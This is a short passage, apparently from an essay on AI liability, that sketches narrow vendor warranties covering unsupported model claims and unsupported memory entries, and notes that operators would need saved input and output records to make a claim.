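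A vendor could promise something narrower than general accuracy. It could agree to compensate an operator, up to a set sum, if the model made a claim that nothing in its context supported, provided the operator had followed the vendor's published advice. A seller of memory software could make a similar promise about unsupported entries that its software writes under default settings. Neither promise would cover a wrong note that the operator supplied. To claim under either, an operator would need to have saved the model's full input and output from the day of the error. Without that record, the operator could not show whether the model had ignored its notes or repeated a false one.
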